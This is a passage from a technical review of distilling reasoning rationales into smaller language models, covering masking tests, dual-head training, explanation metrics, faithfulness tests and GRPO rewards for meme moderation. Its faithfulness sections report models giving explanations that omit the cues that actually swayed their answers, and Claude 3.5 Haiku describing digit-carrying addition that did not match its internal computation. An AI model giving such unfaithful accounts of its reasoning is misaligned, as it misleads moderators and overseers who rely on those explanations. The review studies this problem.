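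Wadhwa and colleagues then replaced a growing share of each rationale with a mask token. When the rationale came before the label, accuracy fell quickly once 40 per cent of the rationale was masked, and at 60 per cent the students did worse than those trained on labels alone. Many of these students produced mask tokens until they reached the output length limit. When the label came first, rationales helped until more than 60 per cent was masked, and beyond that the students matched the label-only baseline.

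Just 15 tokens from each rationale worked about as well as the full rationale, whether they were in order or shuffled. The researchers chose the tokens that contributed most to the correct label, using *integrated gradients*, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to a model's output. For the question of whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, these included "bodybuilders", "more", "strength" and "throw". Words that crowdworkers picked as important on QuaRel helped less, with Gemma scoring 74.77.

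The 15 words closest in meaning to the label were almost useless. They come from a fixed table of word similarities, so a given label always has the same words, and the student can predict them without using the question. The useful words connect the question to the answer, as "strength" does for the bodybuilder. This difference is good evidence for the supervision account.

### Do any extra tokens help?

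In a separate test, Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless placeholder tokens before the label. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of them and then levelled off, but it never did as well as with rationales. Heavily masked rationales, by contrast, gave no benefit either before or after the label. Masks after the label come too late to add computation to the prediction. When the masks came before the label, the students wrote a variable and often very large number of them, whereas the placeholders came in runs of a fixed length, which may explain why only the placeholders helped.

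Extra computation helps much larger models more. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. This filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations, even though the model hadn't been trained on such filler. The researchers could read intermediate values from the model's internal state at the filler positions. When they copied that state from one problem into another, the model's answer to the second problem changed about a third of the time, so the model was using the values. Filler before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

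Filler doesn't always help, even at this scale. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that it had no effect on a multi-step arithmetic test where Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, solved only 0.9 per cent of problems. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on three language datasets, a seven-billion-parameter student was about as accurate with placeholders as with labels only. Extra computation can help, but it can't explain a gain when the model writes the label first.

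Regularisation is harder to rule out. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) trained Mistral-7B to score conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. The researchers averaged scores from three larger or similar-sized models and merged their explanations into one text. Training on scores with explanations gave a lower test loss than scores alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. Students trained on scores alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations stayed stable. For naturalness, explanations reduced the mean squared error on expert-rated conversations from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

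Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words:

- Words from a dictionary barely helped, and on some datasets they did slightly worse than no explanation.
- Words drawn from all the explanations in the dataset beat training on scores alone.
- Words drawn only from explanations of conversations with the same score did better still.
- The real explanations did best.

Pure noise is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation. But words drawn from all the explanations still helped, even though they carried no information about the particular conversation the student was given. They may have regularised the training or taught the student the vocabulary of the task. The paper does not specify whether the words came before or after the score, so extra computation could also have played a part.

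Given this result, the failure of masks in the masking test shows only that they are a weak form of regularisation, not that regularisation is useless. A mask is the same token every time, so a student soon learns to predict it, and it then adds almost nothing to the loss. Varied words keep adding to the loss for much longer.

Measurements inside the models conflict, so they don't settle the matter either. Wadhwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 became confident of the correct label at an earlier layer if it had trained on rationales. Shah and colleagues found that explanations made Mistral less certain in its later layers, except the final one. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation, but the GPT-2 result could equally support the view that better training makes the answer easier to find.

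### A reasoning head that the developer switches off

The method in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* prevents written reasoning from influencing the label at all. The student has two output layers, or *heads*, on the same network. The classification head reads the network's internal state at the last token of the input, before the rationale begins, and outputs a label. The reasoning head learns to predict the input, the rationale and the label as text, and the developer switches it off after training. The two heads share a joint loss:

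$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t}\log p(s_{i,t+1} \mid s_{i,\le t})$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a batch, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label, $s_i$ the full text with the rationale, and $N$ the number of tokens the reasoning head predicts. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the heads. Each loss is an average, so a 150-token rationale doesn't outweigh a one-token label as it does in ordinary SFT.

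The researchers tested four students on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The table shows average scores out of 100. The researchers also ran three controls on the Llama students. In the first, the reasoning head trained on the input and label without a rationale. In the second, it got the correct label with a rationale from a different example. In the third, neither the rationale nor the label matched the input, and both students' averages fell to about 45. The table leaves out this third control.

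| Student | Classification head only | Both heads, own rationale | Both heads, no rationale | Both heads, another example's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.29 | 87.52 | 85.99 | 82.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.09 | 87.23 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.34 | 81.57 | 78.44 | 65.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.50 | 85.05 | not tested | not tested |

All four students improved, by about half a point to four points. Qwen3-4B needed a lower weight on the rationales because it fell below its baseline with equal weights. The gain adds no computation at test time, and the classification head runs roughly 100 times faster than a student that writes out its reasoning.

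Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, but more than half of its improvement came from COPA, a test of cause and effect with only 400 training examples, where its accuracy rose from 72.2 to 89.2 per cent. The two-headed student trained without rationales scored 91.4 on COPA, so the extra text-prediction loss was enough to produce the gain, which fits regularisation better than supervision. On average, however, students with matching rationales beat those without by 1.5 and 3.1 points. The researchers ran each setting once and several of the test sets are small, so differences of this size are only suggestive.

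Mismatched rationales, taken from other examples, hurt performance substantially, while Shah and colleagues' random words helped. This is probably because a mismatched rationale is still a coherent argument and may support the opposite label, whereas random words don't support any label. The harm varied by task. For the smaller Llama, more than half of the drop came from one reading-comprehension task where the classifier nearly stopped working, and on COPA the mismatched rationales did no harm.

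### When the rationale crowds out the label

Training a model to give the label before the rationale doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on Chinese tasks such as stance detection and topic classification, averaging three runs per setting. The seven-billion-parameter student scored 88.51 when trained on labels alone and 84.42 when trained on the label followed by a rationale. The 0.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter students were also less accurate when trained with rationales.

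Shi and colleagues blame the loss function, in which long rationales outweigh short labels. When they averaged the label loss and the rationale loss separately and then added them, the students beat label-only training by 3.6 points for the smallest model and 0.3 to 0.4 points for the two larger ones. The joint loss in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* is nearly the same. Wadhwa and colleagues may have done well without this change because their rationales were short.

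In the same experiments, the seven-billion-parameter student trained with separate losses scored 88.81 when it gave only a label and 81.81 when it wrote a trace first. Writing out rationales made its answers worse, even though training on rationales had improved them. Annotators examined cases where the trace led the student to a wrong answer and found mostly misreadings of the text, with few errors of logic. The traces worked through the whole passage when one key phrase would have been enough, which gave the student more chances to misunderstand something. At 32 billion parameters, the drop from writing a trace was smaller, at 3.7 points.

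Putting a rationale before the label is especially risky when the teacher saw the label while writing it. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from medical histories whether a person would develop dementia within five years. They tested the same rationales both before and after the label. The scores below are ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person who develops dementia than to a random person who doesn't.

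| Student | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

A clinical expert rated the rationales as medically sound, so poor quality doesn't explain the drop. Su and colleagues argue that the teacher selected risk factors to fit an outcome it had already been given. High blood pressure is a reasonable explanation for a patient who developed dementia, but many people who stay healthy also have it. If a student writes a similar rationale before predicting, that rationale can lead it to the wrong answer. When the label comes first, the student predicts from the whole record and then writes the explanation. The gains over label-only training are small for a test set of 853 people, but the improvement over rationale-first training is clear.

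### Why arithmetic is different

In one word problem, a shop buys 14 crates of 12 bottles, breaks 18 bottles and packs the rest in boxes of six. The answer is 25 boxes, but reaching it requires calculating the number of bottles bought (168) and then the number left (150). A student model that answers directly has to work out both numbers within a fixed number of layers, while one that writes "14 × 12 = 168" can take 168 as input and use its layers again for the next step. A rationale written after the answer can't help in this way. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites a theoretical result that written steps let a transformer of limited depth solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

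Most commonsense and moderation examples don't have this structure. The student can store the link between a lock and burglary in its parameters during training and retrieve it in one step, but it can't store the answer to every word problem. This is probably why Zhu and colleagues' student models, which wrote out the steps, gained much more on arithmetic than on language tasks.

A model trained only on labels can also learn the wrong method when a task requires steps that the labels don't show. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a small model trained only on yes-or-no answers to logic problems was almost perfect on its training examples but close to chance on new ones. When the researchers changed how they generated the problems, an even smaller model succeeded, but by exploiting a bias in the data rather than learning the rules of inference.

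Even here, a correct rationale may matter less than expected. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as rationales. Models trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as models trained on the correct steps, and both did better than models trained on solutions alone. This pattern persisted after reinforcement learning. The swapped steps were still well formed, unlike Wadhwa and colleagues' shuffled words, so a model could learn to write them and then give an answer. Extra computation or regularisation could explain the gain. The result comes from small models in an artificial setting, and it doesn't show that wrong intermediate sums would be harmless in arithmetic.

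### What this means for explanations

When a student writes the label before the rationale, the rationale can't have produced the label, though a moderator who sees an accurate label with sensible reasons may assume it did. The rationale may still describe the features of the post that mattered, but the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that it does. Gemma gained almost as much from scrambled rationales, and a student trained on those would write incoherent explanations. If the rationale comes first, it can affect the label, though LeanGuard's probe suggested that much of a guard's verdict is available before it reasons.

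A developer who keeps the reasoning head to generate explanations faces a further problem, because the two heads can disagree. The dual-head experiments also included a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only to write reasoning and an answer. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, this model was right 71.7 per cent of the time, against 92.2 per cent for the classification head of the two-headed student. Using the reasoning-only model to explain the classification head's answers would therefore produce an argument for the opposite answer in at least a fifth of cases.

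## Are a distilled model's explanations good, and do they reflect how it decides?

Distillation can make a student's explanations read more like an expert's. There is less evidence that they reflect how the student decides, and in one medical experiment the reasoning became less accurate while the answers improved. A "good" explanation can mean at least three things:

- *Reference similarity* is how closely an explanation matches a reference text.
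- *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to a reader.
- *Faithfulness* is how far it reflects what actually determined the model's answer.

A moderator deciding whether to trust a label needs a faithful explanation, but faithfulness is the hardest of these to measure, and many researchers assume it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that 21.7 per cent depend on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 do.

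### Comparing an explanation with a reference

METEOR, a metric from machine translation, matches single words in the explanation and the reference if they are identical, share a stem, or are synonyms. It combines precision, the share of the explanation's words that have a match, with recall, the share of the reference's words that do, and gives recall more weight.

BERTScore compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token in its context. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, pair each token with the most similar token in the other text:

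$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here the reference has $m$ tokens, the explanation has $n$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of reference token $i$ and explanation token $j$. The metric was designed to recognise paraphrases that share few words with the reference. For the reference "people like foreign cars", METEOR gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

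Both metrics can miss a reversal of meaning. The reference explanation for the post about the new neighbours is "The post implies that the new neighbours are thieves because of where they come from." If a student writes "The post does not imply that the new neighbours are thieves because of where they come from", every word of the reference has a match, so recall is perfect. BERTScore uses context, but *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) cites several studies in which negation barely changed the scores from metrics of this family. A related metric, BLEURT-20, gave 0.67 to a sentence that paraphrased the reference and negated it.

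*MedMeta* (2026) found the same weakness in medical conclusions. Six model set-ups wrote conclusions from either the correct studies or negated versions of them. Average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the correct studies and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated ones. In four of the six set-ups, the false conclusions scored slightly higher.

Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, so 0.85 doesn't mean that an explanation is 85 per cent right. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions a nonsensical text that scored 0.74. The usual remedy is to report $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $F$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score of random sentence pairs. If $b$ is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their ranking, so a negated explanation that scored above a good one still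 does.

A similarity score also depends on who wrote the reference explanation. In Kmainasi and colleagues' meme study, the score partly measures how much a student model writes like GPT-4o.

### Asking readers

People can judge an explanation without a reference explanation to compare it with. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained a seven-billion-parameter student to predict the statute, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases. A 72-billion-parameter teacher wrote the rationales in four steps, from the facts to the sentence. Three legal experts scored each step as good or bad in 800 cases, without knowing which model had written it. Distillation raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.66 for the analysis of the statutes and from 0.28 to 0.47 for the sentence. The experts agreed well with each other, but a step that reaches the right sentence will usually look better, so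 these ratings partly reflect accuracy.

The traces that readers like best may be poor training material. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed each of 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning trace for questions such as which employer someone worked for during a given period. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3.4 out of 5 for clarity and similar qualities, while short traces generated by a rule scored about 4.8. Yet student models trained on the rule-generated traces gave the least accurate answers, and those trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the most accurate answers for every model tested except Qwen3-8B. This is a reason to train a student model to write an explanation for the reader that is separate from its trace.

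Two of the rating questions in that study, labeled "faithfulness", ask whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it fits the facts in the context. Readers can answer both from the text alone, without knowing how the model reached its answer, so the questions measure plausibility.

### Better answers with less accurate reasoning

Non-experts may find a false explanation convincing, so in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked the facts in each step of a student model's reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for medical exam questions. A judge model, Kimi-K2.6, then assessed individual steps and was instructed to ignore fluency and confidence. Two clinical experts also labelled a sample of 450 steps.

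| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the most common answer in 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error, judge model | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Steps with a factual error, first expert | 22.8% | 35.8% |
| Steps with a factual error, second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% |

The teacher's traces had errors in only 17.3 per cent of steps. The student's error rate rose most in steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, from 31.1 to 61.8 per cent after distillation. Cautious wording was about as common as before, so the tone would not alert a reader to the additional errors. Even on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. Keeping only traces with correct answers would therefore leave many of the errors.

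The size of the increase depends on the judge and its prompt. When Jiang and colleagues used GLM-4-32B as the judge, the increase was 14.3 points with an ordinary prompt and 7.7 points when they instructed it to ignore style, so a model judge's scores can evidently be affected by how a student model writes. But scores rose with every judge, and the experts agreed on the direction of the change.

About a quarter of the increase comes from the 4.3 per cent of training traces for which the teacher had seen the correct answer and reasoned towards it. Leaving those traces out reduced the gap from 16.0 to 11.8 points on a subset of 500 questions. This supports the case against showing the teacher the label, but most of the increase remains without those traces.

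Distillation doesn't always have this effect. The error rate fell slightly on school science questions and by seven points for Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker at medicine. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little evidence of whether the reasoning is right and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style. Meme moderation may fit that description, since the label "hateful" isn't enough to verify a claim about what a symbol in the image means.

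### Testing for faithfulness

Fact-checking an explanation doesn't measure its faithfulness, because a false step can lead a model to its answer and a true step can be irrelevant. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They give four criteria: the written steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasons, the explanation must leave out no important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call soundness "not a strict requirement" but also list it among the necessary conditions. It is better to leave soundness out, because an explanation can faithfully report bad reasoning. If a model flags a post because of a foreign surname, an explanation that gives the surname as the reason is faithful.

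One common test adds a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X." If the model switches to X and its trace doesn't give the professor's view as a reason, the trace has left out a cause. Frequent omissions are good evidence of unfaithfulness, though Barez and colleagues cite a warning that the test can overstate the problem. A model that always mentions the cue may still leave out other causes. Ordinary posts don't contain such cues, so the result may not carry over to the shortcuts a moderation model uses.

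Other tests cut the reasoning short, or delete or change a step, and check whether the answer changes. These tests can understate or overstate how much the model relies on its written reasoning. When researchers removed "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answered 12. The step may still have contributed when it was present, because the model may have another way to reach the answer when one fails. A damaged trace is also unlike anything the model would write itself, and the answer may change for that reason alone. The shuffled rationales in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments caused this kind of problem.

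A further test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer, a property called *simulatability*. For a question $q$, a rationale $r$ and the model's own answer $a'$, it is

$$\text{Acc}(q, r \to a') - \text{Acc}(q \to a')$$

where Acc is the accuracy of the person or model making the prediction. An explanation that ends with "so the post is hateful" makes the prediction trivial without showing why. It is more informative to ask for the model's answer to an altered question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two ways. In one, a judge model reads the explanation and predicts the answer. In the other, a small student trains on the explanations and then makes predictions. The two methods can rank explanations differently, because a text that helps a reader at once may be a poor training signal.

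### A convincing explanation that fails

Suppose almost every training post containing "you-know-where" is hateful, and a student has learned to rely on that phrase. It labels the post "New neighbours from you-know-where. Time to get a bigger lock" as hateful and explains, "The post suggests that the new neighbours are thieves because of where they come from." Fourteen of the 15 words match the reference, and METEOR may accept "suggests" as a synonym for "implies". A moderator would probably find the explanation convincing too.

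A researcher then changes the second sentence, so that the post reads: "New neighbours from you-know-where. Time to bake a bigger cake." The post no longer hints at burglary. If the student still answers "hateful", the lock cited in its explanation didn't decide the label. A reader who believed that explanation would have predicted the opposite label. The student may well produce another fluent explanation for the new post, perhaps that it mocks the neighbours as greedy.

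Replacing "you-know-where" with "number 12" would be a poor test of whether the student relies on the phrase alone or on the implied accusation, because the label should change in either case.

Kang and colleagues ran a test of this type on 500 criminal cases, in which legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug. The model's output changed in the legally expected direction in 43 per cent of cases before distillation and 61 per cent afterwards. The distilled student responds better to the facts that matter, but a student trained only on labels might improve as much, and the researchers don't report results for one. The test also shows only that the predictions follow the facts, not that the written reasons produced the predictions.

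### Borrowed reasons

The loss in supervised fine-tuning doesn't measure whether the teacher's words match what happens inside the student. A student can learn to predict the label from "you-know-where" and separately learn to write the teacher's account of locks and burglary, and both reduce the loss. As the student gets better at imitating the teacher's reasons, its explanations become more plausible but no more faithful to how it decides.

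Models that learn from human writing can borrow reasons in the same way. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through internal features that worked like a lookup table. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added the digits and carried the one, which is how people explain addition in much of the writing it could learn from.

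A student may also lack the knowledge it needs to use the teacher's reasons, so even a correct trace can be of little use to it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures how useful a correct teacher trace is by giving a student the beginning and counting how often the student can finish the problem. The medical results are consistent with such a gap in knowledge, since the student wrote in its teacher's style but made errors in about three times as many steps. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that distilled students copy the length of their teachers' traces without learning the policy behind it. Their average "cognitive alignment" score, a correlation, was 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the models they were trained from.

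Training can still encourage a student to use its own reasoning when the rationale comes before the label.

### Training the answer to follow the rationale

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed both the teacher and the student to make rationales more faithful. The teacher had 20 billion parameters and the student had three billion. They were tested on commonsense questions and fact-checking. The researchers had noticed that the teacher often wrote empty rationales. For example, when asked why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries, it wrote that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit.

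Their remedy for the teacher was *contrastive decoding*, which chooses each token $t_i$ to maximise

$$\log P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}) + \log\frac{P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, a', t_{<i})}$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer and $a'$ is now a wrong or empty one. The second term favours words that the correct answer makes more likely. Suppose the teacher gives "burglary" a probability of 0.2 when the answer is "hateful" and 0.05 when it is "not hateful", and gives "post" a probability of 0.3 either way. Ordinary decoding picks "post". Contrastive decoding gives "burglary" a score of −0.22 and "post" a score of −1.20, so it picks "burglary". In a sample of 100 rationales, the share that annotators thought supported the answer rose from 48 to 63 per cent, although the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

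Wang and colleagues added a *counterfactual objective* to the student's training. The teacher also wrote a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student trained to give that wrong answer when given that rationale. A keyword marked these examples, and the loss counted only the answer. Because the same question could have different answers depending on the rationale, the student had to use the rationale to give the expected answer.

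Both changes generally increased simulatability, and accuracy was about the same as that of other distilled students. Students trained on human rationales were slightly more accurate, but replacing half the words in their rationales lowered their accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 1.1 per cent, so the students were largely ignoring them. Larger students were more accurate and less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions directly.

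SCOTT makes the student's answer depend on its rationale, but doesn't control what leads the student to write that rationale. For example, "you-know-where" alone might prompt the student to write about thieves and then, based on that text, answer "hateful". The student would do well on these tests even though its rationale left out the real cause. The simulatability results also need some caution, because the metric is called "leakage-adjusted simulatability" but the formula in the paper is a plain difference, with no adjustment for rationales that give the answer away.

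### Wrong steps before right answers

Bhambri and colleagues tested whether correct reasoning and correct answers occur together. They used rules to generate short reasoning traces, each naming the type of question and the relevant fact from a passage. They trained some student models on correct traces and others on traces with the wrong type and the wrong fact, but always with the correct final answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

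| Test and student | Answer only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

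Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, about 72 per cent of the students' outputs had a correct answer after an incorrect trace, and only about 23 per cent had both correct. For a moderator, a correct label is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is correct.

Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that the two are independent, but they only found no relationship in their statistical test, which doesn't prove there is none. They also ran the test only on students trained on incorrect traces, where the training itself had removed the relationship. The scoring of the traces looks doubtful too, because on MARCO, students trained on wrong facts picked out the right fact more often than students trained on right ones (52.5 against 40.6 per cent for Qwen).

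The experiment doesn't measure faithfulness directly either. A student might rely on a wrong fact and reach the right answer by luck, in which case its trace would be wrong but faithful.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured whether a model's reasoning trace affects its answer and whether the trace mentions the factors that influenced the answer. They compared three students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models on commonsense, law-school and science questions. They asked each model for an answer before it wrote a trace, after each step and at the end. The distilled students changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, and the instruction-tuned models did so in 25 per cent.

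The 65 per cent figure probably overstates how much these students need their traces. Without a trace, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 19 per cent on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing among five options. Yet it scored 86 per cent on law-school reading comprehension without a trace, and adding one didn't improve the score. A model that can do this surely knows some of the commonsense answers, so it may just be bad at answering before it has reasoned. A comparable instruction-tuned model scored 87 per cent on CommonsenseQA when answering directly, one point more than the distilled student scored with a full trace.

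Lewis-Lim and colleagues then inserted cues pointing to a random option, either as a professor's opinion or as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The table shows how often the trace gave the cue as a reason when the model switched to the cued answer, corrected for random changes. Each cell gives the figure for CommonsenseQA and then the figure for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

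| Model | Professor | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.41 / 0.17 |

The distilled students mentioned the professor far more often than the instruction-tuned models did, but still left the professor out about half the time or more. The two smaller students almost never mentioned the metadata. They may have learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces to comment on what the user says, but not to report whatever influenced their answers. DeepSeek-R1 itself acknowledged inserted hints about 39 per cent of the time in a separate experiment that Barez and colleagues cite.

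In the smaller distilled students, an unfaithful trace could still influence the answer. When these students adopted a cued answer without mentioning the cue, their confidence in it often rose as the trace went on. The cue seems to have steered the reasoning, which then led to the answer. Cutting such a trace short would show that it affects the answer, even though a cue test would show that it leaves out a cause.

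### How far the answer depends on the trace

The medical student model also came to depend more on its reasoning. Jiang and colleagues asked for its answer at successive points in the trace. Distillation lowered the probability of the answer before any reasoning from 0.75 to 0.64, and the lowest probability along the way from 0.69 to 0.49. This counts against the idea that the student settles on an answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. The greater dependence is a concern, though, because more of the steps in the trace also contained false claims after distillation.

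Some evidence suggests that students inherit part of how the teacher uses a reasoning trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looked at *thought anchors*, sentences that strongly influence the reasoning after them. After distillation, the student's attention matched the teacher's more closely on which sentences were anchors, and the four agreement scores rose by between 0.04 and 0.08. This increase is small, and the evidence is only indirect because two models can attend to the same sentence and use it differently.

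Most of these tests concern the trace, which a moderator may never see. In Kmainasi and colleagues' format, the explanation for the reader comes after the label and can't affect it, so the explanation is faithful only if it reports what did. Even if the trace determines the label, the explanation might still be a stock phrase the student has learned to write after "hateful". One could check this by replacing the hidden trace for the neighbours post with one in which the lock is interpreted as an attack on the neighbours' religion. The label should stay the same, and a faithful explanation should now mention religion. If the explanation still mentions thieves instead, the student isn't reporting its reasoning.

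## What happens to these gains when reinforcement learning follows?

In the closest direct test, reinforcement learning (RL) almost eliminated the accuracy advantage of training on rationales. Before RL, a student trained on a teacher's rationales was 1.1 points more accurate on hateful memes than one trained without them. After RL, the difference was 0.1 points. On Arabic propaganda memes, the least accurate student gained the most from RL and nearly caught up with the one trained on rationales.

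Kmainasi and colleagues report these experiments in two papers. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), from March, covers only hateful memes. The June paper, which earlier sections drew on, adds the Arabic memes and a reward for longer reasoning traces. Both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and how it turns rewards into changes in the student helps explain the results.

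### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a model on mathematics problems. PPO, an older method, uses a second network to predict how much reward an output will receive. This network is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO removes the need for the second network by comparing several outputs for the same input.

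For each meme, the student writes a group of $K$ outputs, and a scoring rule gives output $k$ a reward $R_k$. The *advantage* of an output is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_K)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an output has the same advantage, so a correct label also makes the trace before it more probable, whether or not that trace helped the student find the label. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, and Kmainasi and colleagues used 16 per meme.

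The update to the student's parameters $\theta$ increases this quantity, averaged over memes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_{k,t}A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{k,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_k\bigr) - \beta D_{k,t}\Bigr]$$

Here $\rho_{k,t}$ is the probability the student now gives to token $t$ of output $k$, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the output. The clip function limits how far one batch of outputs can move the student. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in the meme experiments, if a token had a probability of 0.5, raising it past 0.6 in a good output or lowering it below 0.4 in a bad one doesn't improve the objective any further.

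The last term is a penalty for drifting away from the model that RL started with. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the drift as

$$D_{k,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the starting model and the current student give to the token. If the starting model gave "hateful" a probability of 0.5, the drift is 0.016 when the student gives it 0.6 and 0.143 when the student gives it 0.9. The weight $\beta$ is small, 0.05 in the June paper. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained moderation models at Meta and got better results with no penalty at all.

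### Scoring a meme

GRPO needs a single number for each output, so Kmainasi and colleagues used a *composite reward* to encourage a correct label, a good explanation and a substantial trace in the right format. This reward is a weighted sum of five scores between 0 and 1. They chose the weights that gave the best macro-F1 on a development set.

| Part of the reward | Weight | What earns the full score |
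|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.35 | A trace, a label and an explanation in the required layout |
| Label | 0.35 | The correct label |
| METEOR | 0.12 | An explanation that matches the reference explanation |
| Trace length | 0.10 | A trace of at least 150 words |
| Explanation length | 0.08 | An explanation of about 100 words |

(The paper gives the minimum trace length as 150 without a unit, presumably words.) For a shorter trace of length $L$, the trace-length score is

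$$\exp\left(-\frac{(L-150)^2}{2\times 50^2}\right)$$

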